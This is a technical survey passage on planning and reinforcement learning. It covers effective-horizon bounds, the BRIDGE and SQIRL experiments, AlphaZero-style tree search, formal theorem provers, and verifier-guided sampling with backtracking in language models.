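*Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (Karwowski and Douglas, 2025) gives an example in which estimating values by random play misleads a planner. A runner in a mountain race chooses between a forest path and a ridge. The forest path is worth 3/4 whatever the runner does next. The ridge leads to a fork where one branch wins the race, worth 1, and the other ends in a chasm, worth 0. Under random play the ridge is worth 1/2 on average, so a planner that looks one step ahead chooses the forest, and more random episodes make this mistake more likely. With two steps of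 look-ahead, the planner finds that the ridge is worth 1.

Laidlaw and colleagues had built an example of this kind for any episode length T. One first action earns 3/4 immediately and nothing afterwards, while earning a reward of 1 requires T correct actions in a row. With k steps of look-ahead, the correct first action appears to be worth 1/A^(T−k), which is at most 1/2, and therefore less than 3/4, until k reaches T.

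### How many random episodes are enough

Let u₁(s,a) be the expected total reward of taking action a in state s and acting at random afterwards. Each further step of look-ahead applies one round of value iteration:

u_(k+1)(s,a) = r(s,a) + max over a′ of u_k(s′,a′)

Suppose that rewards are never negative and that the actions with the highest u_k are optimal in every state. GORP then finds an optimal policy at least half the time with

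m = 6 ln(2TA^k) × max of u_k(s,a)·v*(s)/Δ(s)²

where Δ(s) is the difference between the best and second-best values of u_k in s, and the maximum covers the states on optimal paths. Close decisions therefore make L larger, but only through a logarithm.

For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, which has three actions, one step of look-ahead is enough, and the formula gives L ≤ 10.2. A more careful calculation lowers this bound to 8.1, which corresponds to about 18 million simulator calls. Trying half of all action sequences would take about 10^25 calls.

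Sparse rewards are a problem even when random play ranks the actions correctly. If the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal, an action has a positive random-play value exactly when the goal is still reachable after it, so k = 1 is always enough. But the planner has to reach the goal by chance at least once. If random play succeeds with probability at least p after any action that leaves the goal reachable, then

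L ≤ 1 + log_A(ln(2T)/p)

In the hidden-leaf tree, p is 1/A^(T−1), and L is about as long as the episode. A 100-step maze with nine actions also needs only k = 1, but the best bound on L is 40.3, so the planner could need about 3 × 10^42 simulator calls. The maze has 37,200 states, so a planner that merges repeated states could try every action in every state with about 335,000 calls.

Laidlaw and colleagues also proved that the exponential dependence on L is unavoidable in general. Their example has a hidden reward every L steps, so the planner has to solve one small hidden-leaf problem after another. Any method that can only restart from the beginning needs as many calls as GORP, up to a factor of about 2L.

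### The BRIDGE experiments

To find out how common such MDPs are, Laidlaw and colleagues needed realistic problems that were small enough to list completely. Their dataset, BRIDGE, contains 155 deterministic MDPs: 67 based on Atari games, 55 on levels from the Procgen collection of games, and 33 on MiniGrid grid worlds. The MDPs have 3 to 18 actions, up to tens of millions of states, and episodes of 10 to 200 steps. To keep the tables manageable, Laidlaw and colleagues shortened the games and, in most Atari games, made each action last half a second.

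The paper then tested two standard methods of deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks by trial and error. PPO trains a network to choose actions, and DQN trains one to predict action values. Each method trained for five million steps on each MDP. PPO found an optimal policy in 95 MDPs and DQN in 117.

| Acting greedily on random-play values | PPO succeeds | PPO fails |
|---|---|---|
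| Optimal | 80 | 24 |
| Not optimal | 15 | 36 |

In 104 of the 155 MDPs, one step of look-ahead with the exact values of random play is enough to act optimally. PPO solved 77 per cent of these MDPs and 29 per cent of the others.

Laidlaw and colleagues also tested how well different bounds predict the number of steps that PPO and DQN need. One bound counts all action sequences, another counts the random episodes needed to visit every state and try every action there, and a third counts the state-action pairs. A fourth uses the same look-ahead as GORP but ignores rewards beyond the look-ahead depth. In the table, the correlation compares the predicted and actual rankings of the MDPs that the method solved, and the error is the typical factor by which the bound differs from the actual number of steps. Accuracy is the share of MDPs for which the bound, with the best cut-off, correctly predicts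 success or failure.

| Bound based on | Correlation, PPO | Error, PPO | Accuracy, PPO | Correlation, DQN | Accuracy, DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All action sequences | 0.24 | 7 × 10^10 | 63% | 0.15 | 76% |
| Random visits to every state | 0.35 | 6 × 10^6 | 72% | 0.27 | 85% |
| Number of state-action pairs | 0.26 | 20 | 67% | 0.31 | 77% |
| Look-ahead without random play | 0.69 | 10^5 | 75% | 0.58 | 85% |
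| Laidlaw's effective horizon | 0.81 | 31 | 86% | 0.74 | 86% |

Laidlaw's effective horizon ranks the MDPs best for both PPO and DQN. It is also clearly better than the other measures at predicting whether PPO will succeed, where always predicting success would be right 61 per cent of the time. For DQN, two older measures predict success almost as accurately.

The results for reward shaping are less convincing. This technique adds small rewards for progress, such as opening a door, without changing the optimal policy. In 77 modified grid worlds, the change in the number of steps predicted by Laidlaw's effective horizon had a correlation with the actual change of 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. For the look-ahead measure without random play, the correlations were 0.20 and 0.70. For PPO, the effective horizon's predictions were typically off by a factor of 2.4, while predicting no change was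 typically off by a factor of 1.3.

### Random transitions and SQIRL

GORP learns a fixed sequence of actions, which rarely works if the same action can lead to different states. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, replaced its averages with regression, which estimates values in new states from values in similar ones. Their algorithm, SQIRL, constructs a policy one time step at a time. For step i it does the following:

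1. Simulate m episodes that follow the policy found so far up to step i and act at random from there on.
2. Fit a function, such as a neural network, that predicts the remaining reward from the state and action at step i + k − 1.
3. Work back to step i with k − 1 rounds of value iteration, fitting a new function in each round.
4. From now on, take the action with the highest fitted value at step i.

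For random transitions, Laidlaw's effective horizon is k + log_A(1/Δ²), with total rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Δ is now the smallest gap in any state, so a single close decision can determine it. A gap of 0.01 adds 13.3 to the horizon with two actions, but only 3.2 with 18 actions.

In a linear MDP with d features, SQIRL needs on the order of

kT³dA^L/ε

simulator calls to come within ε of the optimal policy, up to logarithmic factors. Other algorithms manage without the factor A^L in linear MDPs. SQIRL's advantage is that it also works with many nonlinear functions, at the price of another factor of 5^k. The functions only have to fit random-play values and a few rounds of value iteration, and they only have to be accurate on average over the kind of states that the simulated episodes visit.

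Laidlaw and colleagues made the BRIDGE problems random by repeating the previous action 25 per cent of the time. In more than half of them, acting greedily on the values of random play still achieved at least 95 per cent of the optimal reward. Within five million steps, PPO solved 96 of the 155 problems, DQN 76, SQIRL 69 and GORP 26. SQIRL solved 85 per cent of the problems that both PPO and DQN solved, and none that both failed to solve. The number of steps SQIRL needed correlated more closely with PPO's (0.83) and DQN's (0.56) than PPO's did with DQN's (0.48).

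SQIRL's total somewhat overstates its performance, because Laidlaw and colleagues searched for the best k and m separately for each problem. They present SQIRL as a tool for understanding deep reinforcement learning and do not claim it is as practical as PPO or DQN.

### Longer episodes and unknown depths

These examples from BRIDGE show that L can change when the same game runs for longer, so the planning-time bound T²A^L need not grow as the square of the episode length T. The third column gives the smallest k for which u_k leads to optimal actions, and the last gives the best available upper bound on L.

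| Game | Steps | Smallest k | Bound on L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 20 | 1 | 5.4 |
| Breakout | 70 | 40 | 48.5 |
| Breakout | 200 | 105 | 114.9 |
| Freeway | 50 | 1 | 8.1 |
| Freeway | 100 | 39 | 55.4 |
| Freeway | 200 | 3 | 30.3 |
| Pong | 20 | 1 | 3.2 |
| Pong | 100 | 42 | 70.1 |

In Breakout, L seems to grow almost in proportion to episode length, so the number of calls GORP needs grows exponentially. The pattern is less regular in Freeway, where the bound is smaller at 200 steps than at 100.

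These figures are for finding an exactly optimal policy, and a good one may need much less look-ahead. In seven full-length Atari games of up to 27,000 steps, GORP with k = 1 outscored both PPO and DQN in two games and one of them in three more. But Laidlaw and colleagues could not calculate L for these games, because doing so requires a complete table of the MDP. With such a table, value iteration would find the optimal policy directly. A user without the table has to guess k and m, and can't tell from a poor result which was too small.

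The measure also treats every time step as a separate problem. In Pong limited to 30 steps, GORP needed more than 80 million steps to find an optimal policy, while PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 500,000. Laidlaw and colleagues suspect that once the neural networks learn to hit the ball, they reuse the skill in later rounds.

### Tests from 2025

Karwowski and Douglas suggested why random-play values might predict the success of deep reinforcement learning. They studied policies that favour actions likely to lead to success if all later actions are random, even though the policies will choose those later actions themselves. They call this mismatch incoherence and suspect that deep reinforcement learning produces similar policies. In 140 small random MDPs, incoherence had a correlation of 0.24 with an estimate of Laidlaw's effective horizon and 0.40 with how often acting greedily on random-play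 values was wrong. Both correlations are fairly weak, and the experiments did not include deep learning.

A more direct test is to choose problems with a large L and see whether deep reinforcement learning fails on them. In *The Effective Horizon Challenge*, Laidlaw, Khalil and colleagues assembled 43 such problems that should otherwise be easy, with few states, short episodes, shaped rewards and deterministic transitions. PPO found an optimal policy in 8 of them (19 per cent) and DQN in 12 (28 per cent), compared with 61 and 75 per cent of the problems in BRIDGE.

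## 2016 to 2026: search guided by learned values and policies

GORP estimates the value of the states where its look-ahead stops by playing randomly from them. In 2016, AlphaGo combined fast rollouts with a neural network's value estimates, and its successors, starting with AlphaGo Zero, dropped the rollouts. A value network estimates how good a state is, so the search can stop after h steps instead of H. A policy network narrows the search to about b of the A actions in each state. In a deterministic process, the tree then has b^h leaves instead of A^H.

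### Stopping early

Suppose the learned value is off by at most e in every state, and the planner searches h levels before using it. As in sparse sampling, discounting shrinks the leaf error by a factor of γ at each level, so the error at the root is at most γ^h·e. Reducing this bound to e/10 takes ln 10/ln(1/γ) levels, which is about 22 at γ = 0.9 and 230 at γ = 0.99. With two actions, a tree of 22 levels has about four million leaves, and one of 230 levels has about 1.7 × 10^69.

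A shallow search therefore guarantees accurate values only if the learned value is already good. At γ = 0.99, searching ten levels deep reduces the error bound by less than a tenth, and in a game without discounting the bound doesn't shrink at all. But the bound is for the worst case, where every leaf has the largest error. A shallow search can still find a forced win a few moves ahead, because the result of a finished game is exact.

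The states where the error shrinks most slowly determine how fast the values improve overall. *Planning and Learning with Adaptive Lookahead* (2022) therefore proposes looking further ahead only in those states.

Deeper search can also replace some of the learning. Efroni, Ghavamzadeh and Mannor (2019), in *Online Planning with Lookahead Policies*, studied an agent that stores a value for each state and improves it while acting in undiscounted episodes of H steps. With h steps of look-ahead, their bound on the total reward lost during learning is proportional to (H − h)/h. For H = 100, increasing h from 1 to 10 reduces the bound elevenfold. However, each decision takes more computation, in proportion to the number of states the look-ahead can reach.

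### Trying fewer actions

In Go, a search tree ten levels deep has about 10^23 leaves. Limiting the search to five candidate moves per position reduces this to about ten million. For the 230 levels at γ = 0.99, even two candidates per state are too many, and an average of 1.1 would still give about three billion leaves. A search that deep is therefore practical only if the policy is almost certain in most states.

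If the policy's candidates in every state include an action whose q* value is within η of the best action's, considering only the candidates lowers the optimal value by at most η/(1−γ). But if the policy leaves out the only good action, searching longer will not find it.

Restricting the candidate actions also makes tree search possible when actions are continuous. Sampled MuZero draws a small set of actions from the learned policy and searches only those. *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026) uses it as a starting point.

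### AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero

DeepMind's AlphaGo (2016), AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero (2017), and MuZero (2019) share the same search. In each state, it follows the action with the highest

average value + c × π(a) × √N/(1 + n_a)

where π(a) is the probability that the policy network gives the action, N is the number of visits to the state and n_a is the number of times the search has tried the action there. Unlikely actions stay in the tree, but the search rarely reaches them. With c = 1, an untried action with π(a) = 0.001 has a bonus of only 0.007 after 50 visits.

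After the search, the program trains the policy network to match the share of visits that each action received at the root. The improved network then guides the next search. MuZero also learns the simulator it searches in, so it doesn't need the rules of the game. On Atari games it ran 50 simulations per move, which is too few to try every sequence of two actions when there are 18 actions to choose from.

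The search therefore depends heavily on its networks. With a uniform prior and plain averages of rewards, the same rule takes longer than exponential time on the D-chain. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) reports experiments that replaced MuZero's learned policy with a uniform one during the search. In all but one environment, this change reduced performance more when MuZero searched its learned model than when it searched the true one. One explanation is that the learned policy keeps the search close to situations covered in the model's training.

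Shah and colleagues analysed a simplified version of this cycle of search and learning. Tree search improves the value estimates at sampled states, and nearest-neighbour regression extends them to similar states. If k numbers describe a state, about 1/ε^(k+4) samples are enough to bring all values within ε of the truth, and any method needs at least about 1/ε^(k+2) in the worst case. For k = 6, making ε ten times smaller multiplies the first figure by 10^10. Programs that learn from whole board positions or screen images must therefore benefit from structure that the theorem doesn't assume.

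### Visit counts as a regularized policy

DeepMind's researchers designed AlphaZero's selection rule by hand. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, showed that it approximately solves a well-defined problem. Let q(a) be the search's current value estimates and π the network's policy. The problem is to find the probabilities y(a) that maximise

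Σ y(a) q(a) − λ Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/y(a))

where both sums run over all actions and λ = c√N/(A + N). The first sum rewards good actions, and the second is a penalty for moving away from the network's policy. SmoothCruiser's entropy bonus likewise favours staying close to the uniform policy. Here λ shrinks roughly as 1/√N, so the search relies more on its own values as it continues. The solution is

y(a) = λπ(a)/(α − q(a))

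where α is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose two actions have values 0.7 and 0.5, and the network gives the better one a probability of 10 per cent. With c = 1, λ is about 0.2 after 21 simulations, and the solution gives the better action a probability of 32 per cent. After 396 simulations, λ is about 0.05 and the probability is 78 per cent.

AlphaZero always picks an action whose share of the visits is no larger than its share in the solution, so the visit shares move towards the solution. (Grill and colleagues count one extra visit per action to avoid dividing by zero.) If the solution stays fixed, the largest difference between an action's two shares is at most (A − 1)/(A + N), where A is the number of actions and N the number of simulations. With 18 actions, this bound is 0.74 after five simulations and 0.25 after 50, so a short search may leave the visit shares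 far from the solution.

Visit counts have other drawbacks in a short search. After the search finds a strong continuation, the counts take many more visits to reflect it, and training the network on the counts can't raise the probability of an action that was never visited. Grill and colleagues therefore computed the solution directly and used it to choose moves, select actions inside the tree and train the network.

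They tested this change in a scaled-down MuZero on the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man. With five simulations per move, the new version learned faster and reached a much higher score. With about 24 or more, the two versions performed similarly. At five simulations, most of the gain came from the new training target, which fits the explanation that visit counts from so few simulations are too coarse to learn from.

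### Gumbel MuZero

Gumbel MuZero (2022) changes how the search divides its simulations at the root. It relies on Gumbel noise, a kind of random number with a convenient property. If a program adds independent Gumbel noise to the log-probability of every action, the action with the highest sum is a random draw from the policy. The k highest sums give k different actions, drawn without replacement. *MiniZero* (2023) describes the procedure, which works as follows:

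1. Add Gumbel noise to the policy network's score for every action, and keep the k actions with the highest sums.
2. Give each candidate the same number of simulations, drop the worse half, and repeat with the rest.
3. Choose the action with the highest noise + score + σ(q), where q is its estimated value and σ is an increasing function.

With 16 simulations and four candidates, each candidate gets two simulations, and the two survivors then get four more each. This allocation suits the root, where only simple regret matters.

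If the estimates q are correct, the procedure never picks a worse action than the one it would have drawn without searching. The action a with the highest noise + score is an ordinary draw from the network's policy. Any other action has a lower sum, so it can replace a only if its σ(q), and therefore its value, is higher.

According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), such a guarantee is unusual among variants of Monte-Carlo tree search. But the guarantee compares the chosen action with the network's policy, not the best action. It also requires reliable values, and after two simulations an action's estimate comes mostly from the value network. The guarantee doesn't bound the time needed to reach an ε-optimal policy. That time depends on how much the network improves from one round of training to the next.

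### Searching for formal proofs

In a proof assistant such as Lean, a state is what remains to be proved, and an action is a tactic, which is a command that transforms the state. Lean works as a simulator with local access and deterministic transitions, but there is no list of all possible tactics because a tactic is a piece of text.

AlphaProof, from Google DeepMind (2024), combines a language model with AlphaZero's learning method. Together with a geometry program, it scored 28 of 42 points on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, one point below a gold medal. Nature published the method in November 2025 (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). According to *AI for Mathematics* (2026), a single network with three billion parameters proposes tactics and estimates values. On especially hard problems, AlphaProof continues to train during the attempt.

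*Reap* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller open system built on the same design. The system limits the number of tactics it requests in a state to C·N^α, where N is the number of visits to that state and C and α are constants. With C = 1 and α = 1/2, a state would have at most ten samples after 100 visits. The branching factor b therefore grows only in states that the search keeps visiting. The value network predicts how many steps a proof still needs. If it predicts k more steps after a tactic, the tactic's score is γ^k plus an exploration bonus like AlphaZero's.

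Some tactics split a goal into independent parts that must all be proved, and searching the parts separately can save a great deal of work. If each of two parts takes ten steps, with three candidates per step, separate searches cover 2 × 3^10, or about 118,000, sequences. A search for one 20-step proof would cover about 3.5 billion. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes how AlphaProof starts with the part that looks hardest, because the time to complete the whole proof depends on its longest branch.

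Reap's 1.7-billion-parameter model solved 79.9 per cent of the 244 competition mathematics problems in miniF2F, using up to 32 searches of 8,192 simulations each. It solved only 21 of the 660 problems in the harder PutnamBench. As training went on, its proofs needed fewer steps, which made the search tree shallower, but each step did more work in Lean and took longer to run.

### Trees, whole proofs and agents

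Many of the strongest recent provers write a complete proof, run it through Lean and revise it using the error messages, rather than building a tree of single steps. Such whole-proof methods lead the PutnamBench ranking in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (Requena, Letson and colleagues, 2026). *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) and *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describe several of the systems in the table. The last row comes from *MaxProof*, MiniMax's account of its own system.

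| System | How it searches | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof | tree of tactics | silver-medal level, IMO 2024 |
| Aristotle | tree of tactics, plus informal reasoning | gold-medal level, IMO 2025 |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | whole proofs, revised with Lean's feedback | 11 of 12 problems, Putnam 2025 |
| Numina-Lean-Agent | the coding agent Claude Code with Lean tools | 12 of 12 problems, Putnam 2025 |
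| MaxProof | many proofs, improved by a verifier and evolutionary search | above the gold threshold, IMO 2025 |

The results don't show which kind of search is better, because the systems use different language models and different amounts of computation. Some designs are also secret. When Requena and colleagues wrote, no public paper described the architecture of Aleph Prover, the top-ranked prover. The approaches can also be combined. In *Aristotle*, an outer process reasons informally and passes smaller statements to the tree search.

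Requena and colleagues tested how much revision helps on 100 PutnamBench problems with the language model Claude Opus 4.5. Drawing more independent proofs barely helped on the hardest theorems. Letting the model revise its previous attempt gave the largest improvement of any component they added, and letting it keep notes on earlier failures gave the next largest. An error message shows where a proof went wrong, whereas a failed leaf in the hidden-leaf tree gives no information about the other leaves.

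### When a base model makes search tractable

A language model's text can be seen as a path through a tree. The state is the text so far, an action adds a token (a word or part of a word), and the reward comes at the end. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a program with a reliable checker needs about 1,000 attempts on average to find a solution, however many possible texts there are.

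*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) generalised this count with a coverage coefficient C, the largest ratio of a response's probability under the desired policy to its probability under the base model. The desired policy maximises expected reward minus λ times a penalty for moving away from the base model. With rewards between 0 and 1, C is at most e^(1/λ), which is about 22,000 for λ = 0.1 and 2.7 × 10^43 for λ = 0.01. As with SmoothCruiser, a fixed λ limits the difficulty, but the limit grows exponentially in 1/λ.

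They proved that good coverage is necessary for fast computation. Their example hides one good response among many, and d features describe each response. An algorithm that doesn't check a large share of all responses must draw at least about

min(e^(λ²d/2), e^(1/(2λ)), C)

samples. It can search through the possible weights of the features, which takes time exponential in d, or draw from the base model until the good response turns up.

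The SpannerSampling algorithm needs a number of samples polynomial in C, d, 1/λ and 1/ε. It draws many responses but sends only those with sufficiently new features to the reward checker, much as the planners for linear features build a core set. The number of reward checks therefore doesn't grow with C, apart from logarithmic factors. This matters when each check requires a human judgement or a long computation.

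C can still be exponential in the length of the response. Suppose a response has 100 tokens and the base model gives each correct token probability 1/2. The whole response has probability 1/2^100, so C is about 10^30, although the ratio for each token is only 2. Foster and colleagues gave a second algorithm whose computation depends on the ratio per token and is polynomial in the length. It returns to partial responses and builds core sets of them.

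This algorithm requires that the desired policy can also be written token by token, with probabilities that depend on a linear function of the features. Foster and colleagues compare this requirement to the assumption that q* is linear, and they compare the penalty λ to the action gap that keeps errors from multiplying under that assumption.

### Verifier errors and backtracking

A process verifier is a model that scores partial answers, so that a program can steer a language model before it finishes. One natural score is the probability that the base model will complete the partial answer correctly. A program with exact scores can choose each next token with probability proportional to

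base model's probability × score after adding the token

and will then produce every correct answer exactly as often as the base model does among its correct answers. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, showed how small errors in the scores can add up over a long answer.

In one example, the base model picks each letter at random from a, b and c, and an answer is correct if it has no c. The verifier's scores are exact, except that they are 10 per cent too high after every a. This makes the program pick the letter a 52.4 per cent of the time instead of 50. In an answer of 10,000 letters, it writes about 5,238 a's, while a correct answer sampled from the base model would have 5,000, give or take 50. The program's answers are all still correct, but almost none are typical of the base model's correct answers.

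A verifier whose scores are always one step late causes larger errors. Suppose each token is 0 or 1 and the target policy picks 1 with probability 73 per cent. If the score after a token doesn't yet reflect that token, both choices get the same score, and the program picks 1 only half the time. The verifier's next score contains the missing information, but the program has already chosen the token by then.

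Rohatgi and colleagues' algorithm, VGB, can delete tokens as well as add them. At each step it makes no change with probability 1/2. Otherwise it adds a token, with the same weights as before, or deletes the last one, with a weight equal to the current score. In the example with the late verifier, a move from the middle of an answer deletes the last token 65 per cent of the time if that token is 0 and 41 per cent of the time if it is 1.

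If every score is within a factor of 1 + e of the true one and the program can check finished answers exactly, one run of VGB needs about H²(1 + e)⁴ steps for an answer of H tokens. A run may stop at an unfinished answer, so VGB may have to start again up to about H times, for a total of order H³. The finished answers then follow the correct distribution as closely as desired, despite the verifier's errors. If the errors are small only on average, VGB needs on the order of H⁵ steps and the guarantee is weaker. It ensures that VGB is not much less likely than the target policy to produce most of that policy's typical answers.

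The condition on the scores is demanding, so the difficulty moves from the search to training the verifier. If a partial answer can't lead to a correct one, its true score is 0, and a verifier accurate to within a constant factor must also score it 0. In the hidden-leaf tree, such a verifier would reveal the right branch at every step. Rohatgi and colleagues also showed that a small absolute error is not enough for any efficient algorithm to succeed.

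The experiments used small models. On a bracket-completion task, no setting of the tested standard methods beat VGB on both accuracy and variety. When a model with half a billion parameters wrote test cases for Python functions, VGB matched the correct distribution of lengths better than sampling without backtracking, with an error of 70 compared with 92. These gains mostly required more computation.
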